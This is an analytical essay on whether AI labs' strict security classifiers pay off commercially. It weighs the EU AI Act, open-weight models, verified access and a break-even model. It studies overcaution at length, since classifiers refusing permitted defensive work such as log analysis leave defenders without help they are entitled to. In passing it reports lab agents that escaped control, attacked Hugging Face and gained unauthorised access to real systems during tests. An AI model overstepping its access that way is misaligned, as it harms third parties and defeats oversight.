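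Providers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires signatories to analyse several risks, including offensive hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral signed it, but no Chinese lab was among the first signatories.

None of these duties specifies which security requests a lab should refuse. But the Commission can fine a provider that fails to meet them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the act has no similar penalty for refusing defensive work, such as helping a hospital read its own logs. A lab that is unsure where to set its classifier therefore has a legal reason to make it stricter. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, too recently to explain the American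 labs' rules.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic could comply with such an order for Claude within hours. Moonshot could stop offering Kimi in the EU, but European companies would still have the copies they had downloaded.

Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and keeps others closed. It faces the same problem as Moonshot with its open models and has the same choices as Anthropic with its closed ones. Its main difficulty in security work is probably that its models aren't capable enough. AISI's two candidates for the best open model were both Chinese, so a blocked European customer who wants the strongest open model currently has to use a Chinese one.

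The American order that cut off foreign users of Fable in June gave European buyers another reason to want open weights. A company in Munich with every approval Anthropic offers could still have lost access to the model overnight. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that providers can't change or discontinue them once they are in use. Buyers elsewhere have the same worry. 三村, writing for Japanese readers, argues that "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, is important.

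The order probably changed European buyers' plans more than their purchases. The suspension was short, and none of the customers in the published cases gave the order as a reason for switching. The ./techtipsy developer chose open-weight models hosted in the EU because of blocks, data retention and an ID check. Because the Chinese weights run on European servers, neither the US government nor Anthropic can switch them off, and no data has to go to China. Hosting the model in Europe would not fix any weaknesses in the code it writes.

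The table compares the three jurisdictions.

| | Who can force tighter rules | Who gains from looser rules | What the lab still controls after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (mostly closed models) | The federal government, as it did with Fable in June; the EU, for models sold there | Defenders without verified access; labs that want their business; attackers | Who may use the model, what its classifiers block, and whether it stays available |
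| China (mostly open-weight models) | Beijing, through export controls; Washington, indirectly, through limits on chips and pressure on American buyers | Defenders whom American labs have blocked; companies that host the models; attackers | Its own hosted service, the licence terms and the training of the next model, but not the copies people have downloaded |
| European Union (both kinds) | The European Commission, under the AI Act | European companies that want a supplier Washington can't cut off; European hosting companies; attackers | For Mistral's closed models, the same as an American lab; for its published weights, the same as a Chinese one |

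## Does over-refusal weaken the business case for safety?

The business case for safety is the claim that an AI company earns more in the long run by being careful. Careful companies should win customers' trust, suffer fewer costly incidents, face less legal liability and get government permission to release new models more easily. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers. It also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Over-refusal can limit those earnings. It can also damage trust, because a security team whose agent stops working in the middle of an attack may decide it can't rely on the provider.

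Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to put safety ahead of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't force it to loosen a classifier.

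But Anthropic still needs revenue. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use quickly.

### Legal liability

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's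 security practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, which could cost more than the fines.

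The suit shows that a safety failure can bring serious legal trouble, even though California has yet to prove its case. But it gives companies little reason to refuse customers' requests, because the attack came from an internal test and a stricter classifier for customers would not have stopped it. Anthropic had a similar problem despite its strict rules for customers. According to Mills, the company disclosed in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests.

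California also calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. A company that advertises its caution therefore takes on a legal risk if its internal practices fall short, and refusing harmless requests more often does not reduce that risk.

Refusals do help against customers who use a model to attack someone. Anthropic's S-1 lists "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" as possible misuses, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic might have to bear much of the loss itself, so making such an incident even slightly less likely could be worth a lot of money. This is a good commercial reason to block the most dangerous work, but not to block a company from reading its own logs.

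### Driving defenders to open models

Some critics argue that over-refusal costs the provider money without making anyone safer. According to AsiaOne, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". Clem Delangue of Hugging Face wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) made a similar argument based on the attack on Hugging Face.

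They argue that a defender whose request is refused can get the same help from an open model, so the American lab loses the sale. An attacker can use the open model too, so the public gains nothing from the refusal.

Ng would keep refusals for clearly criminal acts and for detailed instructions on harming people. For other requests, he compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms depending on how people use it. The comparison suits open models better than closed ones, because a hammer's maker can't see how customers use it, while Anthropic can see a request to Fable and stop it.

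The best reply to these critics is that attackers can't yet get all the same help elsewhere. In the British and American government tests, open models were far behind the best closed ones at writing exploits. A model that refuses to write a difficult exploit therefore still hinders attackers, at least for some months, but refusing to read an attack log barely hinders them.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Ng quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle. Anthropic uses a similar comparison when it decides which vulnerabilities Fable may look for. They still disagree about how well a classifier can tell the two kinds of task apart, and whether defenders should have to put up with its mistakes in the meantime.

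The critics' argument about revenue is weaker. Customers in the published cases mostly moved only the blocked work elsewhere, and market data show no large loss of customers. A provider may therefore lose little revenue even where the critics are right that a block achieves nothing. The people most likely to suffer are defenders who can neither get approval nor run an open model themselves.

### Launching with a broad block

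Anthropic argues that blocking too much allowed it to sell Fable 5 in June. It launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, and said in its August announcement that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, made a similar point to Fortune (2026), acknowledging that some harmless requests would be blocked at first.

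The same reasoning applies to security. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out that Fable without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public. So an accountant or a web designer could have either a Fable that refused a lot of security work or no Fable at all, and most of these customers lost very little because of the broad block.

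We can roughly estimate what the earlier launch was worth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $5.6 billion a month. In Ramp's data, Fable made up 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. If the same share held for all of Anthropic's revenue, Fable brought in about $640 million a month. Without Fable, many customers would have bought Opus, so we assume only a quarter of this was extra revenue. A two-month delay would then have cost about $320 million.

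Anthropic's argument is weaker because the company partly created the choice between a broad block and a delay. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. If it had moved them earlier, it might have launched on the same day with a more accurate classifier. It could also have kept selling the model only to approved customers for longer, though that would have excluded the accountant and the web designer.

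The argument also weakens over time. An early launch can justify a broad block while engineers train a better classifier, but not once that classifier is ready.

Washington forced Fable off the market three days after launch despite the broad block. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders could have a "chilling effect". OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, and foreign customers might move towards home-grown alternatives. A company that expects such orders has a reason to be strict, but it can't be sure that strictness will prevent them.

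### Selling access to approved customers

Verified access lets a company make money from work it would otherwise refuse. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the safeguards on American models had given competitors an opening. He advised the labs to keep the safeguards but move towards "controlled capability allocation", as AsiaOne reported. Under this approach, a hospital's security team and an anonymous user can send the same request and get different answers.

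OpenAI's Daybreak works this way, and its most permissive models can cost more. OpenAI also has a security scanner that finds flaws, confirms them and suggests fixes. In July it published the code for the scanner's command-line tool but limited the scanner itself to approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). Constantin describes the tool as a direct challenge to Anthropic's Claude Security.

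Identity checks could also protect revenue when a government intervenes. If Anthropic had already verified some customers' nationality in June, it might have been able to keep Fable running for the Americans among them.

The main objection is that verification leaves some people out. They include freelance penetration testers, companies that can't accept the data rules, and volunteers who maintain open-source software and may have no registered organisation to apply through. A small business under attack for the first time probably hasn't applied.

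Most of these people spend little on AI, so a provider can exclude them without losing much revenue. But many large companies depend on software that volunteers maintain, and an unpatched flaw in it puts all of them at risk. Verification could therefore restore most of the business case but leave much of the security problem unsolved. Both companies have offered free credits to open-source projects, but these help only people who also get past the safeguards.

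Charging more for approved access also creates a conflict of interest. If refusals push customers towards a more expensive tier, the provider has less reason to fix mistaken refusals in the ordinary one. There is no sign that Anthropic has acted on this incentive. It twice reduced security blocks for ordinary Fable users in the same autumn that it widened verified access.

### Competition and looser rules

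Competition could push every lab towards looser rules because each lab bears the lost business from its own strictness, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from fewer attacks. If one lab relaxes a rule and gains customers, the others have a reason to follow.

Anthropic acknowledges a related pressure in the S-1. It says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reports. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but it won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. We would expect this from a company that believed slowing down alone would hurt it too much.

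However, labs have sometimes been stricter than their sales interests would suggest. Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing the weights. Anthropic kept 30 days of Fable traffic even for customers whose contracts had ruled this out. After Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

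Anthropic may also lose private customers over its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Nolan, the company warns in its S-1 of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in September.

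The US government penalised Anthropic in February for refusing too much, then penalised it again in June because it had blocked too little. A company gains a government's goodwill by being strict only when it refuses what the government wants it to refuse.

Some of these decisions may have been less costly than they look. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's safety policies tend to help its business, even though its leaders sincerely believe in them. For example, the data it retains for safety would be valuable for training models. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but Thompson suspected that it would start if few customers left over the retention rule. The rule does seem to have hurt sales somewhat. Mowshowitz counts it among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter, and Anthropic has since exempted some organisations.

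Thompson also credits Anthropic's safety mission with attracting researchers, many of them from OpenAI. Customer numbers don't capture this commercial benefit. It probably depends on whether researchers think the company takes catastrophic risks seriously, and hardly at all on how many harmless log files its classifier blocks.

So far, competition has not led American labs to abandon their limits on the most dangerous work. In June, Understanding AI expected Anthropic to reduce false positives without giving up its aggressive approach. That still held in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests but still refused to generate exploits. But six months is a short test, and the government was watching the labs unusually closely throughout.

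### Why Anthropic's growth proves little

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, while Fable had some of the strictest safeguards on any public model. This growth doesn't show that customers like strict safeguards, or even that they don't mind them, because customers couldn't buy the safeguards separately from the model. Many may have chosen Claude because it was good at coding and accepted the blocks as a nuisance. Most of the spending in Ramp's data also went to other Claude models, which had looser rules.

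The growth was also slow by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz attributes this to the retention rule, dissatisfaction with several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that summer reduces use. None of this shows whether security blocks helped or hurt sales. To find out, Anthropic would have to offer similar customers the same model at the same price with different safeguards and compare how much they bought.

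### A break-even calculation

A company can compare the cost of strict safeguards with their benefits. The safeguards pay for themselves when

customers × share doing security work × chance of leaving × revenue per customer < (reduction in the chance of an incident × cost of the incident) + income from earlier release

The left side is the revenue lost. All the numbers in this example are invented:

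- The company has 1 million customers, who pay an average of $10,000 a year.
- 5% of them do security work, and 4% of those leave because of blocks.
- The safeguards cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, and an incident would cost the company $3 billion.
- Launching two months early brings in an extra $50 million, once.

The company loses 2,000 of its 50,000 security customers, worth $20 million a year. It avoids an expected loss of $30 million (1% of $3 billion). With the early launch, the safeguards leave it $60 million better off in the first year. The table shows the results for later years and how they depend on each assumption.

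| Case | Revenue lost | Expected losses avoided | Income from earlier release | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $20m | $30m | $50m | +$60m |
| Later year | $20m | $30m | $0 | +$10m |
| Later year, 20% of security customers leave | $100m | $30m | $0 | −$70m |
| Later year, incident chance falls by only 0.1 percentage points | $20m | $3m | $0 | −$17m |
| Later year, an incident costs $30 billion | $20m | $300m | $0 | +$280m |

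In the first year, the safeguards pay for themselves as long as no more than 16% of security customers leave. In later years the limit falls to 6%, because the company no longer earns anything from having launched early. If the safeguards reduce the chance of an incident by only 0.1 percentage points, the limit is 0.6%.

The answer therefore depends on the expected cost of incidents, which is the hardest part to estimate. A company can measure how many customers leave after a block, but not how many catastrophes its classifier prevented, because serious incidents are rare and most blocked attackers never reveal themselves. Two managers with the same sales figures could reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the classifier cuts the risk ten times as much as the other does.

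The averages leave out important differences between customers. Losing one company that spends $20 million a year would cost as much as losing all 2,000 of the customers above. Losing a heavy user on a cheap subscription may cost little. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 plan could provide $8,000 worth of Claude tokens.

The formula also counts only the company's own costs. If an attacker uses its model to shut down a hospital, patients and insurers may bear most of the harm unless a court makes the company pay. Safeguards can therefore be worthwhile for the public even when they lose the company money.

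### Safety and a badly aimed classifier

The example so far treats the safeguards as a single package, but a company can keep some and change others. Suppose three-quarters of the departing customers leave because of blocks on harmless work such as log analysis, and these blocks provide a tenth of the protection.

| What the classifier blocks | Revenue lost | Expected losses avoided | Net effect in a later year |
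|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work, such as attacks on other people's systems | $5m | $27m | +$22m |
| Harmless work, such as log analysis | $15m | $3m | −$12m |
| Both | $20m | $30m | +$10m |

Together, the blocks make a profit of $10 million, so a manager might leave them unchanged. But the company would earn $12 million more if it could stop blocking harmless work and keep the other blocks. Over-refusal hides some of the value of safety here, because customers and managers see the costs of the bad blocks and the good ones together.

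Anthropic would reasonably object that the two parts are hard to separate. Attackers can disguise their work as harmless, and the safety margin catches some requests that would get past a narrower classifier. If the blocks on harmless work provided half the protection instead of a tenth, they would prevent $15 million in losses and exactly cover their cost. A company that moves its cutoff without improving the classifier could lose more protection than it expects.

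Biology offers some evidence that a better classifier can greatly reduce over-refusal. The August update removed about 85% of biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests, and the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Most of the earlier blocks therefore added little protection beyond what a more accurate classifier could provide, but they let Anthropic sell Fable for about two months while it built that classifier.
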